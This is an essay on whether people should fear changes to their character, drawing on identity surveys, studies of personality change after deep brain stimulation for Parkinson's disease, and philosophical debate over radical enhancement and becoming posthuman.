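Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently removed one mental trait and affected nothing else. Participants rated 62 such pills from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). In their first study, Molouki and Bartels asked 292 people a similar question about themselves. Participants rated how far they would still be themselves if each of 40 characteristics changed, from 0 (really myself) to 100 (not at all myself). The table's second column shows the answers of participants who were told only that the characteristic would change, not whether it would get better or worse.

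| Kind of trait | A change in oneself (0–100) | A pill that removes the trait from someone (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 63 | 61 |
| Personality | 48 | 52 |
| Preferences or desires | 37 | 40 |
| Experiences | 31 | not asked |
| Memories | 26 | 39 |
| Perception | not asked | 38 |

The questions differ, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the order is much the same. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated the findings of Strohminger and Nichols and extended the work to ideology and religion.

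Few of these answers are about survival. In another experiment by Strohminger and Nichols, 148 people read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. They rated whether the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if the operation had no mental effects, 3.7 if Jim lost the memories of his life, and 4.8 if he lost his conscience, which is less than one point past the neutral answer. Molouki and Bartels call what they measured "continuity" instead of "identity", and treat it as a matter of degree. Both studies are better evidence about the fear of losing one's character than about the fear of not surviving.

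### Better and worse

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. When Molouki and Bartels told participants that their traits would improve, the average score was 27, compared with 50 when they said the traits would worsen and 44 when they didn't specify a direction. The gap between improvement and worsening was much larger for morality and personality than for memories, experiences or preferences.

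Judging by the score of 44, people seem to take "your personality will change" to mean almost the same as "your personality will get worse". Molouki and Bartels suggest that people already expect to improve, so they assume any change someone mentions must be something other than improvement. A leaflet warning that a drug "may alter your personality" could therefore frighten patients whose personalities are more likely to improve than to worsen. The same may be true of patients given this warning before brain surgery.

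The philosopher Kevin Tobia found a similar asymmetry in 2015, using a simplified story about Phineas Gage. Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* quotes the version in which Phineas is extremely kind before the iron spike enters his head and remarkably different afterwards. In the other version, the change is equally large but for the better. Participants then rated whether they sided with Art, who thinks that Phineas has changed in some respects but is still the same person, or with Bart, who disagrees. They were more inclined to conclude that Phineas had been replaced by someone else when he had changed for the worse. Tobia calls this the Phineas Gage effect.

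Related experiments concern the "true self", the part of a person that people regard as who they really are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people think a morally good change in someone reflects the true self more than a morally bad one does. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but smaller. On one measure, whether the change was morally good or bad accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers, compared with 39% in the original.

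These findings make the reluctance that Riis and colleagues reported more puzzling. The drugs in their study were all supposed to improve people, and people say improvements leave them largely themselves. Perhaps people welcome becoming more confident over the years but don't feel that confidence from a pill is theirs. That would explain why participants mentioned authenticity, and why a tagline about enabling the self reassured them. Or they may doubt that more kindness or a brighter mood would improve them.

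### Expecting a change and wanting it

In Molouki and Bartels's second study, 299 participants picked which of their own traits they most expected to improve, stay the same or worsen. They then imagined all three outcomes for each trait. The figures use the same scale as before, where 100 means "not at all myself".

| What the participant imagines | Trait expected to improve | Trait expected to stay the same | Trait expected to worsen |
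|---|---|---|---|
| It improves | 19 | 26 | 43 |
| It stays the same | 34 | 18 | 33 |
| It worsens | 69 | 72 | 39 |

A decline that people expected disturbed their sense of self far less than one they hadn't expected (39 against 72). When they expected a trait to decline, an improvement was about as disruptive as the decline. A fourth study, with 399 people, found the same interaction after controlling for the kind of trait and how good it already was. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because people mostly expect to lose memories, which they consider less central to who they are.

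Wanting a change had a similar effect in the third study, which had 310 participants. Participants who wanted a trait to improve felt more like themselves when they imagined it improving (15) than when they imagined it staying the same (33). Molouki and Bartels give the example of a new student who thinks of herself as a future scholar. If her intellect were exactly the same after four years of college, she might feel that she had failed to become herself, even though she would have changed less.

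For these participants, being oneself often means developing as expected. The researchers compare this with how we track objects over time. An iceberg can be the same one we saw last month if it has shrunk but not if it has grown, and the reverse is true of a child.

### Whether the fear is only a dislike

These asymmetries suggest an argument against the fear of losing one's character. If people mainly say they would no longer be themselves when they think a change is bad, then "I wouldn't be me" may just mean "I would be worse", which is a value judgement and not a separate fact about identity.

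Suppose a nurse is offered a pill that would make her calmer at work but less moved by her patients' suffering. She values the calm at 5 and the sympathy she would lose at 3, so she should take the pill. If she then subtracts another 3 because she wouldn't be herself without her sympathy, the total falls to −1 and she refuses. If the debunking argument is right, she has counted the loss of sympathy twice.

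The argument works best against the fear of not surviving. None of the main theories makes survival depend on whether a change is for the better. A living body, a working brain or a chain of memories and intentions can last just as well in a cruel man as in a kind one. People are probably mistaken if they mean literally that the kind Phineas is gone but a cruel Phineas would have survived becoming kind. Tobia's follow-up, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, found that the direction of a change also affects people's judgements about ethical questions in neuroscience, and urges care in using those judgements.

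The argument is too simple an account of the fear of losing one's character. Molouki and Bartels checked whether people were just reporting how far they would fall short of their ideal. In their fourth study, half the participants rated how close each outcome would bring them to the person they would ideally be. On average, a trait that stayed the same scored 37 on this question, but only 21 when the question was about being oneself. The two sets of answers followed a similar overall pattern, so evaluation clearly plays a large part, but people distinguished between the questions.

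People can also see a profound change of character in something they approve of. When Strohminger and Nichols asked participants how much various pills would change a person, one that removed psychopathy scored 74% and one that removed empathy scored 64%. Yet almost everyone would approve of the first pill and deplore the second. This doesn't quite contradict the Phineas Gage effect, because the two pills may not make equally large changes.

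The feeling of no longer being oneself seems to depend partly on how bad a change is and partly on how far it departs from the life one expected. That a change is unexpected is little reason to refuse it. If someone expects his memory to fail at 70 and is offered a pill that would keep it sharp, he may find the prospect strange, but he would be foolish to refuse the pill for that reason.

### Identity as partly a matter of value

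On a reading more favorable to the fear, character identity may itself be partly evaluative, and people who care whether a change is for better or worse are using the concept correctly. Knobe connects Tobia's results with what he calls dual character concepts, which have both a descriptive and an evaluative side. A standard example is "scientist". A woman who runs experiments all day but doesn't care whether her results are true is a scientist in one sense but not in another. Similarly, the cruel Phineas may be the same man in one sense but have lost what made him Phineas in another.

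This fits theories in which a person's core values make her who she is. If the nurse's commitment to people in pain is part of who she is, a pill that weakens it takes away part of her, and one that strengthens it doesn't. We should then expect her to find the weakening pill more threatening, and her fear would be fitting.

Molouki and Bartels doubt that their participants had a fundamentally good self in mind. If they had, no improvement should have felt disruptive, but improving a trait that people expected to decline scored 43. A defender of the good-self view can reply that each person's own values matter, not goodness in general, although it is hard to see which of those values an unexpectedly good memory would conflict with.

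People who agree on all the facts about a change can still disagree about whether the person has been lost, because their values differ. Strohminger and Nichols cite research showing that whether people attribute a moral change to someone's true self depends on their own moral beliefs. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia reverses Parfit's example of the young Russian nobleman, giving him anti-socialist ideals when he is due to inherit his estates. Many readers would see a later change of heart as an improvement, but the young man would presumably dread it as much as Parfit's nobleman dreads becoming a conservative. Each fears losing the values he lives by, so on the evaluative reading each may be right that he would lose part of himself. Whether either has a good reason to prevent the change depends on what his values are worth, which his fear doesn't establish.

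The nurse can't count her loss twice on the evaluative reading either. If losing herself would consist in losing her sympathy, that is still one loss. But her fear may be a sign that she underestimated it. She may have put the loss at 3 because she thought only of her shifts on the ward and forgot that sympathy is also why her friends confide in her and why she took up nursing. If she now puts it at 6, she should refuse the pill, and she can give what she had forgotten as her reason.

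## Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

The pills in those surveys were hypothetical, but surgeons have been implanting electrodes in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease since the 1990s. A patient who fears the operation would change her can find out what happened to people who had it.

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, and this loss causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Drugs that replace the dopamine usually work well for about five years. After that, many patients have "off" periods, when a dose wears off and the symptoms return. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes, usually in a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus, and connects them to a pulse generator below the collarbone. A clinician sets the strength and frequency of the pulses, and the patient can switch the system on and off. According to *Triple perspective*,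 stimulation reduces "off" time by four to six hours a day. The operation is elective, so patients have time to think about it.

In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) explain why deep brain stimulation might affect more than movement. The brain circuits that control movement run alongside others involved in planning, emotion and self-restraint, and the current may spread to them. Patients also have to get used to relying on a machine in their brain, and to a daily life that may be very different from before.

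### How the worry began

*Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* (Cyron, 2016) traces reports of mental side effects back to 1995, when one of the first patients had temporary confusion and hallucinations. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes one of the more alarming later cases, a 64-year-old man who attacked hospital staff and his family two days after surgery, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation.

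Interviews suggested that less dramatic problems were common. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine interview studies, including an early French one that followed 29 patients for up to two years after surgery. In the French study, 17 of the 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working went back to their jobs. Some patients said they felt like a robot or "an electric doll".

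These troubles can arise without a change of character. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, discuss the "burden of normality", the difficulty of abruptly becoming well after chronic illness. If a man's wife has dressed him for years and he can now dress himself, the couple have to work out new roles in their marriage, even if his values and temperament haven't changed.

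### What patients feared losing

Most early researchers interviewed patients only after surgery, when it was too late to record what they had been like before. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) followed patients from before surgery until a year after it. Of the 58 consecutive patients approached after the Cleveland Clinic approved them for surgery, 54 were eligible and 52 took part. Before the operation, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, then separately rated how strongly the patient showed each one. They repeated the ratings 6 and 12 months after surgery, and 49 pairs completed all three rounds.

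Average ratings rose among both patients and care partners. For individuals, Merner and colleagues counted a change as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation between the first round and the six-month round. Patients reported 43 meaningful changes, of which 38 were gains (in 23 patients) and 5 were losses (in 4 patients). The other 22 patients had no meaningful change. Care partners reported 42 meaningful changes, of which 5 were losses.

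| Kind of characteristic | Losses (patients' ratings) | Gains (patients' ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as humour and optimism | 0 | 7 |
| Care for others | 0 | 5 |
| Cognitive abilities | 2 | 5 |
| Self-regulation, such as independence and hard work | 1 | 7 |
| Other virtues, such as integrity and humility | 1 | 7 |
| Physical abilities | 1 | 7 |

Patients named the characteristics in the first row most often, and none reported a meaningful loss in them. The changes were also unrelated to how much patients' movement had improved, so patients don't seem to have rated themselves as funnier or kinder just because they could walk better.

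Four patients out of 49 is about 8%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

### What the ratings leave open

The study had no control group, so it can't show that stimulation caused the gains. Patients may have rated themselves unusually low at the start because they were about to have brain surgery. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, mention evidence that patients waiting for this operation differ in personality from healthy people of the same age, perhaps because of stress. If so, their ratings would probably have risen after the wait even without stimulation. On the other hand, the disease gets worse over time, so similar patients who didn't have surgery might have declined over the same year, and the disease could also have caused the losses in the study.

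All the patients came from one clinic, which had screened them carefully, and all had accepted surgery. The figures therefore leave out anyone who refused for fear of changing. Such people may simply be more anxious than others, but some may have had good reason to think they were at special risk, such as a history of mania.

Higher ratings also don't show that patients were still judging themselves by the same standards. A woman who rates her patience at 50 before surgery and 70 afterwards may have become more patient or just easier to please. Merner and colleagues doubt that patients were talking themselves into being satisfied, because the later ratings were made at least six months after surgery. But a change in standards could last much longer than that. The partners' ratings are better evidence, because the partners didn't have brain stimulation. Even so, a husband who has lived with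 a very ill wife for ten years may have come to expect less of her.

A patient could also keep all three characteristics and acquire a new one that she would hate. If she had named kindness, humour and faith, a new urge to gamble might not affect any of those ratings. The researchers did add a fourth scale, which rated how much the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions as a whole had stayed the same since the first symptom.

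Some changes may take longer than a year to appear. *Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Clinically Defined Parkinson's Disease* cites a study that followed patients for six years after the operation. The share with low mood in their "off" periods fell from 39.1% to 10.1%, and the share with euphoria when their drugs were working fell from 37.7% to 1.4%. But apathy rose from 2.9% to 24.6%. Someone who most fears losing her drive should give the rise in apathy more weight than an average rating after 12 months, although the disease itself also causes apathy.

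### What relatives notice

In their review, Wilt and colleagues found very little evidence that stimulation changes basic personality traits such as extraversion or agreeableness. They found more consistent signs that it helps people pursue their goals in work, leisure and social life. The review is not independent support for the Cleveland study, because Wilt, Merner and Cynthia Kubu worked on both. The reviewers point out that most of the studies were too small to detect any but the strongest effects, and that only one was a randomised trial.

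Relatives often report more change than patients do. Sremic and colleagues cite a study in which 22% of patients and 44% of caregivers noticed changes in mood or personality. They also mention reports of greater impulsivity, mainly from families. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* also found a shift towards impulsivity, and recommends asking someone close to the patient, since patients may be unaware of the changes.

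Among the 117 caregivers whose interviews Cavallieri and colleagues reviewed, one wife said of her husband, "He's definitely not the man I married." Another said, "In some ways I have got my husband back." A third wished her husband were still as he had been when ill, "always nice and docile", instead of wanting to go out and meet new people. Although her complaint is good evidence that he had changed, it only weakly supports the claim that the change was bad for him. We can't tell from the interviews how common such changes are, partly because one of the nine studies they reviewed recruited only patients who had developed psychiatric symptoms from stimulation.

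Scharfenort and colleagues asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, which of 44 characteristics had increased or decreased in the patient since treatment began. Twelve of the patients reported becoming less extraverted, and 14 of the relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. Patients tended to think they had become more agreeable, while relatives tended to think they had become less agreeable.

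These results look very different from Merner's, perhaps largely because the researchers counted change differently. Scharfenort and colleagues counted a trait as lower if its decreases outnumbered its increases, even by one item out of eight or ten. Merner and colleagues ignored any change smaller than a standard deviation. Most patients could change slightly while few lose much that they value. The relatives were also relying on memory, often after several years in which the disease had progressed.

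### Refusing also leads to change

A patient who refuses surgery still has Parkinson's disease, which affects character as well as movement. Wilt and colleagues report that people with the disease tend to be more cautious and less interested in novelty. About 30–40% have depression or anxiety, and estimates for apathy range from 17% to 70%. The rate of apathy six years after surgery, 24.6%, is within that range, so the disease may have caused much of the rise.

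A patient's drugs may change her too. Levodopa and similar drugs can make people impulsive, and some patients start to gamble, overspend or become hypersexual. The drugs can also relieve apathy, which may return when doctors reduce the dose after successful surgery. Patients who refuse surgery usually take more of these drugs than those who have it. *Earlier Intervention with Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* describes a trial that randomly assigned 251 fairly young patients to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. After two years, doses had fallen by 39% in the first group and risen by 21% in the second. Quality of life improved by 26% with stimulation but did not improve with drugs alone.

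Scharfenort and colleagues also studied 15 patients who had no electrodes but received levodopa through a pump into the intestine. Ten said they had become less conscientious, and 11 relatives reported the same change. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) found that both patients with stimulators and patients on drugs alone scored lower than healthy people for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Only extraversion was clearly lower with stimulation than with drugs alone (23.0 against 27.6). But the patients with stimulators had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with 8.7 for those on drugs alone, so the disease could explain at least part of that gap.

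Patients may hope that surgery will restore their character. Sremic and colleagues describe some who felt more like their former selves afterwards. Cavallieri and colleagues quote a woman who was troubled that her husband stayed at home watching television before the operation, "because that's not who he is". A man in his position who refused surgery to remain himself would have to decide whether he meant the man who watches television or the man his wife remembers. Neither surgery nor refusal would keep him exactly as he is, so he should compare how he is likely to change with the operation and without it.

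### Fear of the surgery itself

For *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease* (2020), Cabrera, Kelly-Blake and Sidiropoulos interviewed 20 patients in Michigan who had already had the operation. The fear patients mentioned most often was of the surgery itself, including being awake during it and coming out more disabled. About 10% had worried that the operation would change their personality, and that worry usually faded once they had talked to their doctors. One woman was not concerned about personality change because "It's the same thing with pills".

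These patients had all had surgery, so they too reveal little about people who refuse it. For *Are Patients Ready for "EARLYSTIM"?* (2017), Sperens, Hamberg and Hariz interviewed 23 Swedish patients who had not had surgery, including three who had declined to be assessed for it. They worried about damage to the brain, poor balance, and having no treatment left to try if it failed. One man recalled a fishing trip from 25 years earlier and feared the electrodes would be too close to his memories. Some had friends who had become quieter or more depressed after the operation and no longer seemed their "usual self". Most regarded surgery as a last resort, and one woman said she might consider it when she could no longer brush her teeth.

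A fear of losing one's character can contribute to a refusal without being the main reason for it. If a man would refuse anyway because he fears a haemorrhage, evidence about personality is unlikely to change his mind. It also makes sense for him to wait while his drugs still work well, since he has less to gain from surgery now than he may have in five years.

### Checking a particular fear

"I will lose my sense of humour" is a much easier fear to check against patients' experience than "I won't be me any more", and the Cleveland results are fairly reassuring about it. A barrister who is afraid of losing her verbal fluency has better grounds for concern. Sremic and colleagues report that a decline in verbal fluency is the most common cognitive effect of stimulation in Parkinson's patients, and that stimulating a different target, the globus pallidus internus, seems safer for cognition.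 Once she has said what she is afraid of, she can ask her surgeon about that target before deciding whether to refuse altogether.

She must also decide how bad the loss would be. Suppose that 4 patients in 49 suffer a serious loss and the other 45 get the relief they hoped for. She should refuse only if the loss would be more than about 11 times as bad for her as the relief would be good (45/4). If the true risk is 20%, that threshold falls to 4 times. A barrister who lives for her work might well think that losing her fluency would be four times as bad as her tremor is now. This calculation favours refusal in one respect, because it counts every loss as an effect of surgery, including any that the disease would have caused anyway.

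### Whether she would switch it off

Doctors often count reversibility among the advantages of stimulation. If half of the patients who suffered a serious loss switched the device off and returned to their earlier condition, 2 in 49 would be left with the loss. To justify refusing, the loss would then have to be more than 22 times as bad as the relief is good. If none of them were willing to switch it off, the loss would still have to be more than 11 times as bad.

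Some patients would see no reason to undo the changes. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people who moved much better after surgery and had no complaints, while their families reported harmful, overexcited behaviour. One wife in the review by Cavallieri and colleagues said her husband enjoyed his new energy so much that he disliked having the device turned down. She compared it to an addiction. Whether such a person's approval should count is a separate question, but someone deciding beforehand can't assume she will want to undo a change just because she dreads it now.

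Switching off the stimulator may also fail to restore the patient's earlier state. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient with no history of bipolar disorder whose mania continued long after the stimulation stopped. Richter (2026) notes in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that turning a device off is much easier than reversing the surgery.

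Even when switching off stimulation does restore a patient's character, the resulting disability can be too much to accept. Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch patient in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after his operation, stimulation had made him manic, with delusions of grandeur and serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the settings, his judgement returned but he was bedridden, and they could find no setting in between. They considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off. In that state he chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

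The change in this man was reversible, and his clear-headed self still chose mania over immobility. Someone who fears a change of character may instead imagine her present self pleading to come back. Richter criticises the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer for speculating that the man may have felt more authentic when stimulated, since he left no testimony that he did. His choice can be explained more simply by how bad it is to be bedridden.

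A patient might try to protect herself by leaving instructions for doctors to remove the device if her personality changes. Richter thinks such instructions could help if she became untreatably manic and could no longer decide for herself. But if "only" her personality had changed, Richter argues, removing the device against her will would intrude too far on her autonomy. She could instead ask her husband to tell the clinic about warning signs, such as large debts or sleepless nights, and agree in advance to let her doctors try other settings. In the two cases of hypomania, doctors readjusted the stimulation in response to the families' reports, and the hypomania went away.

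## Radical enhancement and attachment to the present self

Nobody has ever had an intellect far beyond the human range, so a woman considering one can't ask earlier patients what happened to them, as someone considering electrodes for Parkinson's disease can. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks she should refuse, even if the procedure is safe and she would be delighted with the result.

According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves important abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond that. His benchmarks are Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Blackford considers a drug that lets someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds a borderline case, but an implant that lets them run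 like a cheetah clearly radical.

### Whether she would remember her old life

Agar's argument starts from autobiographical memory, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary on the website of IEET, a think tank. The brain stores outlines of events, not a video recording, and when we remember something we fill in the outline with what we now know and care about. Agar thinks this may be why Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, was said to have forgotten being president. The outlines of those years may have survived, but Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

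A radically enhanced woman would know a lot and could look up recordings of her earlier life, but she would care about different things. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote his summary. If he could ride that far without effort, the trip would be about as memorable as a walk to the kitchen. People also tend to care more about their future than their past, so an enhanced person would have little reason to revisit such memories.

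Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who comes from a world with sixteenth-century technology. Enhancements make her much stronger and faster, and let her sense radio waves, operate machines by thought, and switch off pain and tiredness. She cares less and less about who she used to be. Her people were backward and patriarchal, which gives her other reasons to lose interest. Agar suggests that radical enhancement would tend to have this effect anyway, but a novel is poor evidence for that. A woman who left the same society without any enhancements might feel much as Anaplian does.

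The comparison with Reagan is also weak, since he lost knowledge and an enhanced woman would gain it. Many adults remember the day they first rode a bicycle because it mattered so much to them then, even though riding one is now trivial. Agar has a better case about what the enhanced woman would want to remember than about what she would be able to remember. She might be able to recall her wedding in perfect detail but never want to.

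He claims only that radical enhancement *could* cut her off from her past, and that she would be wise to avoid the risk. Danaher notes that the argument is meant to apply to both numerical identity and an "evaluative" identity, which consists in whatever makes a person's continued existence worthwhile. The argument is more convincing about the second, since someone who forgets their own wedding is plainly still numerically the same person.

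### Pleasures and relationships on a human scale

Replying to Danaher in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) emphasises what enhanced people would stop caring about. We read Jane Austen for what she tells us about human beings, and we love our families in distinctively human ways. Agar thinks both assume human-level abilities. He does not claim posthuman lives would be worse. He thinks there is nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee either, but given his values, it would be a mistake for him to become one.

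In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies describes how Agar expects radical enhancement to affect couples. If a wife is enhanced and her husband isn't, the interests they share will become too simple for her, and their marriage may come to resemble the relationship between an adult and a child. If both are enhanced, their new interests may diverge. Either way, Agar thinks they have a strong reason to refuse enhancement, even if each could later find someone who suited them better.

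Davies considers the worry reasonable but exaggerated. A woman who tires of Bach because she now wants more complex music than anyone can imagine today will probably still love music. If she and her husband both enhance, they may still share that love. If only she does, they can still enjoy sport, sex, food and travel together, as long as she can use her new intelligence elsewhere.

Davies also sees no need for Agar's claim that we should protect these values because they are human. A young radical who fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has the same kind of reason to resist that change, even though ruthless capitalism is entirely human. On this view, the strength of such a reason depends on how much a person's present values matter to them, so someone who has never enjoyed Austen and finds other people tiresome has less reason to refuse radical enhancement.

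Agar's reasons against enhancement apply only to very powerful enhancements, which are also likely to bring the greatest benefits. Davies therefore thinks the benefits could outweigh those reasons. But some benefits will matter little to a woman deciding whether to enhance herself. If her son is sick, she already wants to be clever enough to find him a cure, but she may not want an art form that only her enhanced self could understand.

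Vaccari argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that we have no reason to pursue benefits we can't understand. But someone can sensibly try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because she knows she enjoys risk and flying. In the same way, the woman could want to understand physics better without being able to imagine the theories she would learn. Blackford thinks we probably have to choose by our present values, but adds that these usually include some openness to changing them.

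### How large the risk would have to be

Agar's argument depends on how likely a person is to lose interest in her old life after enhancement, and he doesn't give a figure. Suppose her present life is worth 100 to her. The enhanced life would be worth 200 if she still cared about the same people and projects, and nothing if she didn't. She should then accept enhancement only if the chance of losing interest is below 50%. If a life without her old attachments would still be worth 50, because she would at least be comfortable, she should accept at any risk below about 67%.

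These figures apply only if she can keep the life she has. In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher points out that the alternative to enhancement may be death. In that case even a small chance of keeping what she values could make enhancement rational. Agar accepts this, and compares enhancement in that case to jumping from a car that is speeding towards a cliff. He thinks she should still prefer a moderate enhancement if that would also save her. He adds that this argument is not a reason to reject radical life extension.

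### Why our present level should be the best one

People may also prefer their present abilities simply because they are used to them. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are "status quo bias" and cite evidence that it is common. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose between combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one.

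Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad for people to become more intelligent, we ask them whether it would be good for people to become less intelligent. Almost everyone will say no. They must then believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a point from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Very few points on a long scale are like that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence were at one. Anyone who thinks it is should explain why, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

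We sometimes have good reason to keep a trait as it is. For example, evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. But it also limited the size of our brains, because food was scarce and babies had to fit through the birth canal, and neither constraint matters as much now. Transition costs could also justify staying as we are, although Bostrom and Ord point out that we would bear them only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

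The test is most effective against people who reject every enhancement. Agar can easily pass its first part because he would welcome somewhat more intelligence. He only has to explain why the improvement should stop near the top of the human range, and he argues that most of what we value depends on human-level abilities. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive about very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. They also allow that a sufficiently radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person.

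Bostrom and Ord extend their reversal test with a story about a poisoned water supply. The poison causes mild brain damage, so everyone has gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they have ever been unless someone intervenes. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. If so, the gene therapy would also have been good if there had never been any poison.

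This argument is convincing for small improvements. If the woman wouldn't poison herself to avoid becoming slightly cleverer, she is not very attached to her present level of intelligence. But if the poison's disappearance would make her so much cleverer that she could no longer hold a conversation with her husband, she might well want something to slow the change.

Attachment also raises a problem for the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar. When the researchers let them swap, about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord don't rely on this result, because the students may have become fond of their mugs, which needn't be irrational. The same could be true of someone who is fond of her life. A mother who wouldn't exchange her son for either a cleverer boy or a duller one doesn't have to believe that his intelligence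 is optimal.

### Wanting to become posthuman

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that becoming posthuman could be very good for most of us. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far greater than any human could now attain without new technology.

Bostrom describes radical enhancement as you might experience it. At first your bad knee recovers, you concentrate more easily, and you hear layers in music you had missed. You watch less television and play the saxophone in a jazz band. By your 170th birthday you are listening to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak", and playing a game that is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years. Bostrom compares people who doubt that such lives could be better to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley, even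 though the land outside is so much larger that it probably contains something valuable.

He sees that a posthuman life could be good without it being good for one of us to become posthuman. Joe Bloggs may admit that Joseph Haydn had the better life. But to become Haydn he would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills, along with his personality, and it is doubtful whether he would still exist. Bostrom argues that a person could keep these things while becoming posthuman. The case for saying that her identity lasts is strongest if the process meets these conditions:

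- it adds to her capacities without removing any;
- it happens gradually, over a long period;
- she freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

Agar could accept most of this list and reply that radical enhancement is unlikely to meet the conditions about desires and relationships. Bostrom's own story gives this reply some support. In its early stages, while your abilities are still within the human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends and find new ones who share your interest in more important things. Your old friends may not agree with Bostrom that your life has improved "by any reasonable criteria".

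Bostrom recognises that a promise can affect whether becoming posthuman is good for someone. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, and one of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman, the change might be bad for him overall. But Bostrom thinks most people could still keep their commitments after the change, often better than before. He also doubts that simple pleasures would disappear, since someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. This offers some reassurance to readers who fear they would stop enjoying Austen, but less to a husband who may not want his wife to value him as a simple pleasure.

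### Growing up a second time

Bostrom argues that the best evidence that becoming posthuman can be good is that we have all been through a similar change by growing up. An infant who grows up and an adult who becomes posthuman would both keep their identity on a generous standard and lose it on a strict one. But nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up, so losing identity in the strict sense can't be much of a misfortune. If people normally became posthuman, we would pity anyone who didn't.

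Agar replies that adulthood is the stage at which a person has the resources to make final plans for her life, and that childhood prepares her for it. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive she is, because the adult she will become will be better informed and may reject the choice. A woman who plans to become posthuman puts herself back in the child's position, because she has to treat her marriage and career as provisional until her enhanced self has assessed them. She also has no posthuman parents to tell her what posthumans usually want. And if each enhancement makes her want another, she may never reach a stage at which her plans are final.

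On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher objects that Agar comes close to winning the argument by definition, because he defines adulthood as the stage after which no one has higher authority over a person's values. Danaher also thinks the lack of guides is temporary, since the first people to become posthuman could help the rest.

Davies answers the worry about endless improvement by imagining an infinitely long beach that gets slightly nicer the further you walk. Anyone who always insisted on a better spot would never sit down. But most people could walk for a while, choose a place and enjoy it, knowing the next one would be a little better. Someone could stop enhancing herself in the same way, and Davies sees no reason why everyone must stop at the human level.

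Agar's letter clarifies that an adult's authority comes from her rational capacities. He suggests that children could escape the authority of their future adult selves by resolving not to grow up, but that most of them want to grow up. That desire can't be the whole explanation of why growing up is good for them. Suppose a boy hates the idea and is offered a pill that would keep him a child forever. According to Davies, Agar thinks taking such a pill would be unwise because mature interests are valuable. That seems a better explanation, since the boy can't yet plan a life or love someone as an equal. An adult who refuses enhancement can already do both. So growing up matters more than becoming posthuman, but becoming posthuman might still be worthwhile.

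### Changing gradually

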